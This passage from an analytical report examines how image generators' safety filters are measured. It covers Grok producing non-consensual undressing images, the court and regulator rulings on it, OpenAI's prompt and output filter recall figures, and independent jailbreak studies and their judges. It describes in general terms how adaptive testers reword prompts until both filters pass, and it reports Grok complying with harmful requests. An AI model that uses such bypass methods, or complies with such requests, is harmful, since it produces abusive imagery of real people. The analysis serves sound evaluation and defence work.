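Most of this fall came before X announced the clothing rule. It might be due to the paywall of 9 January or to changes that the company did not publicise, but users may also have changed what they asked for. Suppose a generator with no teapot filter gets 1,000 requests a day, 600 of them for teapots. If teapot requests drop by 550 after a critical news story, teapots make up 50 of the remaining 450 pictures. Their share has fallen from 60% to 11%, although the generator has not changed.

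On 19 January AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. The figure a few days earlier was 10%, but the difference probably has more to do with where the samples came from than with any change in the filters. Outsiders can see private conversations only if users share them, and users may be more likely to share some kinds of images. The total may also include fictional adults, whom Grok's "spicy" mode was designed to show.

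Such samples include requests that a reporter would never think of or would not be willing to send. But they leave out the requests that Grok refused, so researchers can't use them to calculate the recall of its filters. xAI has the missing records, but when the Canadian office asked how many harmful deepfakes Grok had made, the company replied that it had no reliable way to produce a breakdown for standalone Grok. X Corp. could say only that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada.

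### What courts and regulators have decided

By early December 2026, a Dutch court had ordered the companies to stop, and Canada's privacy regulator had found the safeguards unproven. The British and European investigations were still open, and two American states had just sued.

In the Dutch case, the companies' lawyers wrote on 6 March that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted child abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Offlimits made its video three days later. The judge found that the companies had not shown their measures to be effective and that Offlimits had raised reasonable doubt. The judge also noted that the companies' arguments conflicted, since they said elsewhere in the case that a complete guarantee was technically impossible.

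A single video could refute such an absolute denial, but to refute a claim to block 95% of requests, Offlimits would have had to count its attempts. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reports that xAI argued it should not be penalised for the actions of malicious users. That argument has some force against a demand for perfection, but less against the Reuters results, because those users had stated their bad intentions and Grok usually complied anyway.

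The court banned the use of Grok to generate images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent, or to produce child abuse material in the Netherlands. The court also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while people can exploit it to make illegal content, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. The ruling was interim, and the court did not measure how often the safeguards failed.

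Before the hearing, the companies' lawyers had asked Offlimits for its exact prompts, the account and tool it had used, the dates and the results. A vendor needs these details to investigate, but it would be sensible for a tester to withhold some of the successful prompts. A vendor that has them all can block just those, and the tester then has none left to check whether the fix blocks other prompts too.

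In June the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada acknowledged that X Corp. and xAI had deployed a "layered set of safeguards", but it recorded the complaint as unresolved because the companies had not shown that the safeguards worked. The companies disagreed but committed to further measures. The commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, asked for powers to make orders and impose penalties in the office's news release.

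British law has a gap similar to the one in the patch. In February Ofcom (2026), the communications regulator, said it could investigate how X handled illegal images but could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating such images. The Online Safety Act generally covers a chatbot's pictures only if users can share them with one another on the service, the chatbot found them by searching the internet, or they are pornographic. A company could therefore satisfy Ofcom about X while its app continued to make illegal images that the Act does not cover.

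Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists an audit of X and Grok that Ofcom planned for February and March, using accounts it controlled. This could provide better evidence than a newspaper test, but Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, gives no results from it. By then Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had made no provisional finding. It got X to fix a fault that let some users without verified ages see pornography, but said this was not directly related to the reports about Grok. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), a story on the October update, mentions the Reuters results, which a reader could easily mistake for Ofcom's own.

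The European Commission opened its case on 26 January to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case had reached no outcome by 3 December, when Vergnolle pointed out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok. X must by law assess risks from its service, and Vergnolle argues that every version of Grok is either part of that service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, X would have to assess all the routes together.

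On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Elon Musk's companies under consumer protection laws. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, reports that Virginia calls X's January statements about the new restrictions "false, deceptive or misleading", because users could still make the images through the standalone app and website. Virginia also says that Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent". This might help explain some of Grok's compliance, although Reuters' reporters had given it little reason to assume good intent.

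SpaceXAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, responded that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. No court has ruled on the states' allegations. Both lawsuits draw heavily on news investigations, so they add little independent evidence about the filters. They may add more if the states obtain the companies' internal records.

### A hijab and a dress

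Few people would dispute that a filter should have stopped the pictures in the Reuters test, but chatbots responded differently to a request the Guardian tried in October 2026. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports that the newspaper asked chatbots to alter AI-generated portraits. ChatGPT and Grok removed a woman's hijab but refused to remove a woman's dress. Gemini at first refused to remove the hijab, replying that it could not alter pictures of real people without permission, although the woman was not real. After the testers reworded the request, it drew her without the hijab. Anthropic's Claude, which cannot make or edit images, replied that it would refuse even if it could.

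Whether ChatGPT and Grok failed depends on what the filter is supposed to forbid. Suppose a tester sends a product ten requests to remove a hijab and ten to remove a dress, and it grants only the ten hijab requests. A judge who counts only nudity will record no failures, while one who counts the removal of any garment the wearer would refuse to take off may record ten.

ChatGPT replied that removing a hijab changes a head covering, while removing a dress exposes the body. It added that showing the hair of someone who wears a headscarf can still be "a meaningful violation of privacy or religious practice". Grok described the hijab edit as a fairly simple change to clothing and hair. A chatbot's explanation may not match the rule applied to the request, but both explanations fit a policy built around nudity.

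Grok also offered to put the woman in underwear instead of removing her dress entirely. That would have broken the rule X announced in January if the photograph had shown a real person, but it may have been allowed here because the woman was invented. Using invented people spared anyone the indignity of the edits, but it left open how the products would treat a photograph of a real person. Reuters had avoided this limitation by using photographs of its own reporters. The test was a response to a real case, in which a French member of parliament shared a picture of a Muslim woman that had been altered to remove her hijab and long dress. Nobody has established which software produced the picture.

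A wider rule would also block some legitimate edits. A woman who has stopped wearing a hijab might want to remove it from an old photograph of herself, and a stranger might want the same edit to humiliate her. An output filter that checked only the finished picture would have to allow or block both.

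## Vendors' own tests of their filters

Reuters could count how often Grok complied, but unlike a vendor, its reporters could not see which filter had stopped a request or what the blocked picture would have looked like. In April 2026 OpenAI published a test of ChatGPT Images 2.0's prompt filter and output filter on the same forbidden pictures. Readers can work out from the results how much each filter adds to the other.

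### Two filters and 685 forbidden pictures

OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures in every category it tracks, and generated 3,112 images from them in the standard mode. Its grading model classified 685 of these (22.0%) as forbidden. OpenAI then checked separately whether each filter would have caught each of the 685. This can't be checked in normal use, because a request blocked by the prompt filter produces no picture for the output filter to examine.

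| | Output filter caught | Output filter missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter caught | 469 | 60 | 529 |
| Prompt filter missed | 129 | 27 | 156 |
| Total | 598 | 87 | 685 |

(OpenAI gives the 60 and the 27. The 469 and the 129 follow by subtraction.)

Of the 685 forbidden pictures, the output filter caught 598 (87.3%) and the prompt filter caught 77.2%. The output filter also caught most of the pictures that the prompt filter caught. But the prompt filter caught 60 of the 87 pictures that the output filter missed, which is a good result for a filter that doesn't examine the picture. Together, the two filters caught 658 pictures, a combined recall of 96.1%.

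If the two filters' misses were unrelated, the prompt filter would have missed about 20 of the 87 pictures that the output filter missed, since it missed 22.8% (156 of 685) overall. It actually missed 27. If it had been no help with the output filter's misses, it would have missed all 87, so the filters were much closer to independent than to redundant on this test. Some of the excess over 20 may be luck, since a departure this large from independence would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

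The most likely reason for the rest is that some pictures are harder for any filter to catch. Suppose that 100 of the 685 pictures are borderline, showing a little blood on a bandage, for example, and the other 585 are blatant. Suppose the output filter misses 36 borderline and 51 blatant pictures, and the prompt filter misses 48 and 108. These numbers are invented, but they add up to the real totals of 87 and 156. If the two filters' misses are independent within each group, 36 × 48 / 100 = 17.3 borderline pictures and 51 × 108 / 585 = 9.4 blatant ones get past both filters. The total of 26.7 is close to OpenAI's 27, although the example assumes no defect that the filters share.

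More generally, if the filters' errors on any given picture are independent,

combined recall = 1 − (*m*₁ × *m*₂) − *c*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two filters' average miss rates and *c* is the covariance of their miss rates across pictures. The covariance is positive when pictures that are hard for one filter tend to be hard for the other. Here *m*₁ × *m*₂ is 2.9%, and both filters missed 3.9%, so *c* is about one percentage point.

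The filters may also share defects. OpenAI's safety reasoning model checks both inputs and outputs, so a blind spot in it could affect both checks. OpenAI does not say how much of the "prompt layer" in its table is this model and how much is the separate text classifiers that run before it.

### Fewer forbidden pictures, but harder ones

OpenAI ran the same prompts in thinking mode. The first run produced so few forbidden pictures that OpenAI repeated the prompts to get a better estimate of recall. Of the 6,944 pictures from all runs, 464 (6.7%) were forbidden. The output filter missed 107 of these, and the prompt filter missed 242. If the filters' misses were independent, both filters would have missed about 56 of the same pictures (107 × 242 / 464). Both actually missed 58.

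These filters were almost perfectly independent, but their combined recall was only 87.5%. The prompt filter caught 48% in thinking mode, compared with 77% in standard mode. Thinking mode presumably softens forbidden requests most reliably when they are obvious. The requests that still lead to forbidden pictures would then be the innocently worded ones, which are also harder for the prompt filter to catch.

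As a result, thinking mode made almost no difference to the share of forbidden pictures that would have reached users. In standard mode, 27 of 3,112 pictures (0.87%) were forbidden and passed both filters. In thinking mode, 58 of 6,944 (0.84%) did, although the model had produced forbidden pictures 70% less often. If the filters had kept their standard-mode recall of 96.1%, the share would have been about 0.26%. So the two filters failed independently of each other but apparently not of the image model, which is effectively a third layer because it avoids producing some forbidden pictures itself.

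Grading errors could also explain the result. If the grading model wrongly marked about 0.8% of all pictures as violations, and the filters rightly let those through, both modes would show a similar rate of apparent misses whatever thinking mode did. OpenAI's totals are consistent with both explanations. Because some prompts were repeated, the 58 misses may also come from far fewer prompts.

### When one prompt defeats both filters

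A *common-cause failure* occurs when several safeguards fail for the same reason. For example, one flood can stop two backup pumps in the same basement, even if they otherwise break down independently. For image filters, the common cause can be the prompt, because its writer influences both the text that the prompt filter checks and the image that the output filter checks.

Suppose the teapot vendor's prompt filter misses a quarter of the descriptions on its test list and its output filter misses an eighth of the pictures. If the misses are unrelated, about 3% of forbidden teapots get through when prompts are picked at random from the list. An adaptive tester instead tries wordings until one passes the prompt filter, then keeps that wording and varies the style of the picture until a teapot also passes the output filter. With the final prompt, the prompt filter might miss 95% of the time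 and the output filter 90%, so more than 85% of her attempts would succeed.

This can happen even if the two filters' errors are independent on every attempt. The 3% is the product of the filters' average miss rates over the vendor's list of prompts, and the tester has chosen a prompt that both filters miss far more often than average.

A few prompts that always produce a forbidden picture and always get past both filters would barely change the results in OpenAI's table. Adding ten would raise the number missed from 27 of 685 to 37 of 695 and lower combined recall from 96.1% to 94.7%, even though the filters would catch nothing for someone who used only those ten prompts.

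Mindgard's joke prompt looks like a real case, since it evidently got past both filters of Images 2.0 within weeks after OpenAI published these figures. Such a miss is compatible with a combined recall of 96.1% on OpenAI's own prompts.

The monitor for Images 2.5 also evaluates the prompt's intent, so the two checks are less separate. A prompt that misrepresents its purpose could now cause errors in the check on the picture too.

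### Why the same test gives 96.1% and 99.1%

OpenAI also reports that 99.1% of the outputs in standard mode were safe. This rate and recall both reflect the same 27 missed pictures, but recall is calculated over the 685 forbidden pictures (3.9% missed) and the safe-output rate over all 3,112 pictures (0.9% unsafe). The grading model found the other 2,427 pictures harmless, so they did not need blocking.

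The safe-output rate therefore depends heavily on how often the model draws something forbidden in the first place. Without any filters, the rate would have been 78.0% in standard mode and 93.3% in thinking mode. A vendor could also raise it by adding easy prompts to the test. With 3,112 more requests for pictures of mugs, Images 2.0 would score 99.6% with the same filters and the same 27 misses.

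The safe-output rate is the better measure of the whole product on a given list of prompts, because it counts milder pictures as successes, but recall is the better measure of the filters. For someone who already has a prompt that reliably makes the model draw forbidden pictures, recall on that prompt matters and the 2,427 harmless pictures are irrelevant.

### The September results

For Images 2.5, OpenAI tested two models, called Sunburst and Flare, and ran Images 2.0 again for comparison. Sunburst showed an unsafe picture for 1.09% of the prompts and Flare for 1.41%, against 1.64% for Images 2.0. The results varied a good deal by category:

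| Category | Sunburst: safe picture | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: unsafe shown | Flare: unsafe shown | Images 2.0: unsafe shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
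| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

For sexual prompts, safety depends almost entirely on the filters, since only about one in ten prompts led to a safe picture. If every blocked prompt would otherwise have produced something forbidden, the filters caught 89.1 of every 89.6 such pictures, a recall of 99.4%. The same calculation gives 78% for wrongdoing, a category that covers both violent and non-violent kinds. Few wrongdoing prompts led to unsafe pictures, mostly because the model usually drew something harmless. Wrongdoing is also the only category in which both new models did worse than Images 2.0.

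The "other" category combines religious satire, attempts to get around the rules, requests based on uploaded images, and compromising pictures of real people. Mindgard's first case belongs here, and perhaps the joke prompt does too. Because the category is so mixed, readers can't tell how often either kind of request succeeded.

None of the changes in how often unsafe pictures were shown was statistically significant. OpenAI used *McNemar's test*, which suits an experiment where two models receive the same prompts. The test uses only the prompts on which the models had different outcomes, and checks whether these favour one model by more than chance would explain. OpenAI concludes that the new models are generally "on par with or better than" Images 2.0 and notes that the minor regressions are not significant, but neither are the reductions in unsafe pictures. Both new models did draw a safe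 picture significantly more often, and the filters blocked significantly less, which suggests that the model improved more clearly than the filters did.

OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts it used, but the number must be small in some categories. The extremism figures are consistent with as few as 39 prompts, in which case the fall from 2.56% to zero would be a difference of one unsafe picture. The sexual content figures are consistent with 193 prompts, with four unsafe pictures from Images 2.0, two from Flare and one from Sunburst.

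The overall figures fit 3,112 prompts, the same number as in April, with 51 unsafe pictures from Images 2.0 and 34 from Sunburst, though they also fit some other totals, such as 2,200. The difference between the models was not significant. If the counts of 51 and 34 are right, McNemar's test would have found a significant difference had more than about ten prompts produced an unsafe picture with both models. So at least 40 or so of the 51 prompts that produced an unsafe picture with Images 2.0 did not do so with Sunburst, and about two dozen or more did so only with Sunburst. Some of this turnover would appear even if OpenAI ran the same model twice. Still, the total can fall modestly while most of the prompts that produce unsafe pictures are new.

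### Two figures for Images 2.0

In April, 0.87% of the pictures from Images 2.0 in standard mode were forbidden and escaped the filters. In September, OpenAI reported a rate of 1.64% for the same product, nearly twice the April rate. A gap this wide would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred.

OpenAI does not explain the difference, and several things could have changed:

- **The prompts.** OpenAI may have written harder ones, or added more requests that involve uploaded pictures. The apparently identical total is a hint that it reused the April list, but only a hint.
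- **The grading.** In April OpenAI took the consensus of ten judgements per picture. In September it mentions automated policy labels, which it warns may contain errors, without describing how it produced them. A stricter reading of the policy would raise the figure even if every picture and every filter stayed the same.
- **The filters.** OpenAI revises these continuously, and it does not say whether the September baseline used the April filters or later ones. It had added safeguards against the joke prompt in June, which should have lowered the figure if anything. But it could also have loosened a threshold somewhere to block fewer harmless requests.
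- **The mode.** The September baseline does not name one. It was probably standard mode, since 75.2% of prompts led to a safe picture, close to the 78.0% in April and far from thinking mode's 93.3%.

I would give most weight to the grading and the prompts, though this is a guess.

Whatever the cause, the gap between the two measurements of Images 2.0 (0.77 percentage points) is larger than the gap between Images 2.0 and Sunburst (0.55). Comparing Images 2.0's 0.87% in April with Sunburst's 1.09% in September would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's filters had got worse. OpenAI avoided this mistake by retesting Images 2.0 alongside the new models. Only comparisons within a single test are very informative.

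### What counts as blocked

The September table also has a column for "Unsafe Generation Blocked", which OpenAI defines as cases where its moderation stack blocked the prompt and the user saw no picture. That definition would also cover prompts that a filter stopped before the model drew anything, although the heading implies that a forbidden picture existed. Some of those prompts might have led to harmless pictures, as most of the April prompts did.

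In April, 22.0% of the pictures were forbidden. In September, the blocked and unsafe shares for Images 2.0 added up to 24.7%. If OpenAI used the same prompts and the same standard both times, the extra 2.7 points could be requests that the filters blocked unnecessarily. If the standard changed, they could equally be pictures that a stricter grader judged unsafe in September.

OpenAI marks a higher blocked share as better, which is odd because a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. Sunburst had a lower blocked share than Images 2.0, mainly because it drew safe pictures more often, which is an improvement.

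The column also doesn't separate the prompt filter from the output filter, so nobody can repeat the April calculation for Images 2.5. OpenAI could probably supply the breakdown. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about overly strict moderation, a developer posted an error message that gives the stage of the block as "output" and the category as "sexual". The developer had asked for six pictures and received none. The developer also reported that the service sometimes returns fewer pictures than requested without explanation, which would make blocks hard for outsiders to count.

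### Images 2.6 and what Google publishes

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), it can make short animations, which give an output filter several frames to check instead of one. Its system card covers safety evaluations and safeguards, and OpenAI has published a separate model card for a classifier that detects child abuse images. Comparing the 2.6 results with those for earlier versions runs into the problem of the two Images 2.0 figures, unless OpenAI tested the versions side by side.

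Google's cards for its image models report picture quality in detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) compares the model with four others on 16 measures, such as text rendering and chart editing, with margins of error. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) does the same on nine measures and includes OpenAI's and xAI's models. Neither card gives any safety results for pictures, though both list the kinds of tests Google ran: automated and human evaluations during training, attempts by specialist teams to find weaknesses, checks by evaluators outside the development team, and reviews before release.

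So Google has results of some kind but has not published the figures. The omission is not evidence that its filters are worse than OpenAI's, but it prevents any comparison between them. Google also says that it keeps updating its sets of test queries, which is sensible but would make its figures hard to compare over time even if it published them.

OpenAI publishes less about the free moderation filter it offers to other developers. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) says the filter accepts both pictures and text, but gives accuracy scores only for text, from tests in September 2024. The filter checks pictures for sexual content, violence and self-harm, but checks only text for hate, harassment, illicit advice and sexual content involving minors. A company that relied on this filter for its image generator would have no published figure for how many forbidden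 pictures the filter misses.

### What a fixed test set can support

All of OpenAI's figures come from a *fixed test set*, a list of prompts chosen in advance and not adapted to how the system behaves. Such a set is good for comparing two versions of a product if the prompts, grading and settings stay the same. It can also show which categories the filters handle poorly and how much one filter adds to another. The results give an estimate with a known margin of error. The April test had 27 misses in 685, which puts the share of forbidden pictures that escape both filters between about 2.7% and 5.7% for similar prompts.

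A filter's test score applies only to prompts like those in the test. In 2025 OpenAI tested the safety stack of its GPT-4o image tool on three sets of prompts. With every layer switched on, the tool produced no unsafe output for 97.1% of prompts from outside testers, 97.5% of synthetic prompts, and 93.2% of a set meant to reflect real use. The stack was the same each time, so the differences come from the prompts and the way OpenAI graded them. Surprisingly, the score was lowest on the realistic set rather than on the prompts designed to provoke unsafe output.

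The figures also don't give a rate for ordinary use, as OpenAI points out. OpenAI wrote the test prompts to produce forbidden pictures, which most people aren't trying to make. Applying the 1.09% rate to the 4 billion images people now make with its models each week, which gives about 44 million, is therefore not a meaningful way to estimate how many are unsafe.

The 2026 cards also leave out false positive rates. Every prompt in these tests asks for something forbidden, so the tests can't measure how often the filters block a harmless request. OpenAI published such figures in 2025. On the outside testers' prompts, the filters alone let through unsafe output 4.5% of the time and wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When OpenAI added the chat model's refusals, unsafe output fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. The September table doesn't show whether Sunburst's result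 came with a similar rise in wrongful refusals.

In April OpenAI tested its monitor on 772 pictures that carried biological risks. It reported that recall and precision were "comparable" to those of its text systems but gave neither number, a smaller omission than the others.

OpenAI publishes no results from before and after a particular fix, which is the most serious gap for judging patches. Rerunning the same test set could also mislead. Suppose OpenAI blocked the exact prompts behind the 27 pictures its filters missed in April. A second run would catch all 685 pictures, a recall of 100%, even if changing one word in each prompt brought every missed picture back. To find out whether a patch blocks more than the reported wording, a vendor would have to test it on variants that the people who wrote it had never seen.

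## Independent laboratory tests and how they count a bypass

Outside laboratories write their own attacks, so their tests can include variants that a vendor has never seen. They usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that they count as producing a forbidden image. Published rates for commercial generators run from zero to more than 80%, and they vary widely even for a single product. On DALL·E 3, Xu and colleagues reported 85.7% for their method in 2025, and Cao and colleagues reported 31.3% for theirs. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) reran or rebuilt several earlier methods and judged the pictures more carefully, and most of the rates fell to near zero.

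All four authors work for White Circle, an AI company, and the study presents their own search method as better than earlier ones, so they benefit if the earlier methods look weak. They also labelled the pictures themselves. They withhold their attack prompts, which is responsible but makes their headline results hard for others to repeat. Their measurements of other people's judges are probably the most useful part of the study, and these don't depend on how well the new method works.

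### One experiment, three success rates

Suppose a laboratory tests the teapot vendor's filters. It starts with 10 requests for teapots, rewords each in 10 ways and sends every wording 10 times, which makes 1,000 attempts. Thirty attempts produce an image of a teapot, and these come from 12 wordings of 6 of the original requests. The laboratory can truthfully report a success rate of 3% of attempts, 12% of wordings or 60% of requests.

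*Comparison requires valid measurement*, a 2026 Microsoft paper by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, identifies this problem in published research on text models. In one comparison, a new method scored 89% and its rival 31%, but the new method drew 392 responses to each request and needed only one success, while the rival drew a single response. A request with a 1% chance of working has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The Microsoft team also sent undisguised harmful requests to an older Llama model, 50 times each, with the model's randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

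Success over many tries describes the chances of someone who wants one forbidden picture, since that person can keep trying, as Mindgard suggested when Grok refused Axios's attempts. The rate per attempt is better for estimating how much forbidden material a given number of requests would produce. But comparing the success rate over 50 tries before a patch with the rate over one try after it would show an improvement even if the patch did nothing.

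The choice of prompts also affects the measured bypass rate. Jin, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakDiffBench*, asked people to relabel a widely used set of 4,703 supposedly harmful prompts, and about 36% turned out to be safe or irrelevant to image safety. A perfect filter would let those through, so counting every unblocked prompt as a bypass would give it an attack success rate of about 36%.

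Jin and colleagues use a stricter definition, counting a bypass only if the picture passes both filters, contains something forbidden, and matches the original prompt. This is sensible for comparing attacks, but it leaves out forbidden pictures that pass both filters without matching the prompt, which a vendor would presumably want to know about.

### When the judge is wrong

Kharlapenko and colleagues collected human labels for about 1,300 pictures from several products and compared them with the verdicts of automatic judges that earlier studies had used. One judge, a free nudity detector called NudeNet, missed almost everything on some products. The study's introduction gives its recall as 4–8% on well-defended products, but the detailed results vary more, with recall of about 5% on Google's Nano Banana 2, 8% on DALL·E 3, 12% on Nano Banana Pro and 24% on GPT Image 2, OpenAI's 2026 model.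 These samples are small, and the 5% is one picture out of 22.

On Leonardo.ai, a much more permissive service, the same detector found 55%. A likely reason for the difference is that a good output filter removes the pictures a simple detector would recognise, so those that get through are mostly hard to detect. A judge that works well on a weakly protected generator may therefore fail on a strongly protected one.

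Another popular judge, a general vision model called InternVL2, made the opposite error and flagged too many pictures. On Nano Banana Pro, it caught 23 of the 26 pictures that people had confirmed as violations, but it must have flagged about 120 of the 164 pictures in total.

False alarms do the most damage when real violations are rare. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 pictures, of which 20 (2%) are forbidden, and uses a judge with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. The judge flags 16 of the 20 forbidden pictures and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The tester reports 65 successes, or 6.5%, and three-quarters of them are mistakes. In general,

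measured rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

With this judge, the result depends on the true rate as follows:

| True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 2% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42.5% |

The judge overstates bypass rates below 20% and understates those above it, which makes successful patches look less effective than they are. If a patch cut the true rate from 2% to zero, the measured rate would fall only from 6.5% to 5%.

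*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends reversing the calculation, as medical researchers do when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The tester subtracts the false positive rate from the measured rate, then divides by the difference between the judge's recall and its false positive rate. Here that gives (6.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 2%, which is the true rate. But the tester needs human labels to measure the judge's error rates. If the false positive rate were really 6%, the same measured rate of 6.5% would correspond to a true rate of only 0.7%. In an example from the paper with a noisier judge, it took about 200 labelled examples to get the margin of error within five percentage points either way. That margin is far too wide for rates this low.

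The correction can also mislead when a tester compares two products. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for both can bias the comparison if the judge errs differently on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are still 46% for one and 60% for the other, because the judge's errors lower the first figure and raise the second. The same could happen when comparing one product before and after a patch. If the patched generator draws more near misses, such as a person in beige clothing, the judge may raise more false alarms.

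Other comparisons with human labels found large differences between judges. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), three image classifiers agreed with people on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of 400 generated pictures. *Going PLACES* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma 2, a moderation model, rated as safe 55.5% of the pictures that participants in a testing project had marked as harmful. Some of that gap is probably because the test used the model's three standard categories (violence, sexually explicit material and dangerous content), while the participants could object to other things.

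Human labels are imperfect too. The White Circle labellers sorted pictures into no violation, borderline and explicit violation, with little guidance, and only explicit violations counted as a successful bypass. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.46–0.57 for nudity and only 0.24 for hateful pictures, which is one reason the study ranks methods only on nudity. Outside labellers might draw the line somewhere else.

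### Why the earlier methods fell to near zero

The study's rerun of the method by Cao and colleagues shows how much a reported success rate can depend on both the judge and the denominator. With NudeNet as the judge, the method succeeded on DALL·E 3 for 17 of 33 prompts, or 52%. With the stricter judge, only 3 of 990 attempts produced a forbidden picture, or 0.3%. The first figure is a share of prompts and the second a share of attempts. The three pictures came from at most three prompts, so the share of prompts that succeeded fell from 52% to at most 9%, which is a large drop but smaller than the comparison of 52% with 0.3% suggests.

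The evidence about the 85.7% figure is weaker. Xu and colleagues had not released usable code, so Kharlapenko and colleagues built their own version from the published description and tested it on a generator they ran themselves. This version succeeded for 73% of prompts by its own judge and 6.7% by the stricter one. The result makes the original figure look doubtful, but Kharlapenko and colleagues did not rescore the original pictures, and DALL·E 3 may have changed since Xu and colleagues tested it.

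A poor judge can weaken the attack as well as misreport its results. Both methods learn from the judge's feedback, so rewarding harmless pictures trains them to produce more. When the White Circle team trained both methods with the stricter judge, the share of forbidden pictures rose from 0.3% to 1.7% for the method by Cao and colleagues, and from 2.9% to 8.3% for the rebuilt one. The earlier near-zero results were therefore partly due to training with a poor judge.

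For three other methods, the product tested mattered more than the judge. White Circle's versions succeeded 92–100% of the time on openly available models with weaker protection, close to the originally reported rates. On DALL·E 3, all three scored zero, both with human judges and with the methods' own judges. White Circle says that vendors often patch prompts that once worked, which would fit these results, but it did not test DALL·E 3 before and after any particular patch. It also had to replace some of the language models that the original methods relied on, because those models now refuse to help.

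### A stricter threshold

The clearest evidence that filters can stop known attacks comes from the White Circle team's experiment on a generator it ran itself. The team combined FLUX.2, an open image model, with OpenAI's moderation filter and changed only the threshold for sexual content. The filter blocked scores of 0.85 and above at the lenient setting, and 0.05 and above at the strict setting.

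| Earlier method | Forbidden pictures at 0.85 | Forbidden pictures at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt version of the method by Xu and colleagues | 8.3% | 0% |
| An older method, adapted from text models | 13.0% | 0% |

Both methods had learned with the stricter judge, and the image model stayed the same, so the threshold is the obvious explanation for the fall. Training them directly against the strict setting did not help, because they had almost no successes to learn from.

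The zeros don't rule out occasional bypasses. The first row rests on 75 prompts with five rewrites each, so the true rate could be as high as about 1%, or higher if rewrites of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. While collecting training examples, the team also got 3 forbidden pictures from 1,550 attempts at the strict setting, compared with 51 from 1,444 at the lenient one, which is a reduction of about 95% in the rate.

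The strict setting stopped the known attacks and reduced the success rate of a new one, White Circle's own search, to about 5% of prompts, according to the automatic judge. The true figure is probably lower, because people rejected many of that judge's positives on other products. The experiment doesn't include a count of harmless requests blocked at 0.05, and a threshold that low could block many. It also tested only two settings, so one in between might have stopped the known attacks while blocking fewer harmless requests.

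### The same product at 3% and 95%

On the commercial products, White Circle's search produced nudity that human reviewers confirmed as a violation for 13.3% of prompts on DALL·E 3, 9.5% on Nano Banana 2 and 3.3% on GPT Image 2. With the automatic judge alone, the rates would have been 24.4%, 15.8% and 5.1%. A prompt counted as a success if any of three pictures broke the rules, so the rates per picture are lower. The reviewers apparently saw only pictures that the judge had flagged, so the totals exclude any violations it missed.

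The paper gives no margins of error. The budget allowed roughly 500 prompts per product. If the prompts were independent, that would put GPT Image 2's rate between 2% and 5%, but they weren't fully independent because the search kept reusing what had worked. None of these rates describes what an ordinary user, or even an ordinary attacker, would achieve.

They also apply to only one kind of picture. On Nano Banana 2, after a correction for the judge's false alarms, the rate was about 9% for suicide, 21% for graphic violence and 47% for self-injury. These estimates are rougher, partly because the labellers often disagreed, for example about whether a red liquid was blood.

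The rates can be far higher for harms that are not visually shocking. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 generators with 669 requests for things such as forged records and guides to dangerous activities. GPT Image 2 refused the largest share, only 5.4%. Of the pictures it made that the researchers could score, 94.6% got more than 4 out of 5 for how fully they carried out the harmful request. The same model scored 3.3% in the White Circle test.

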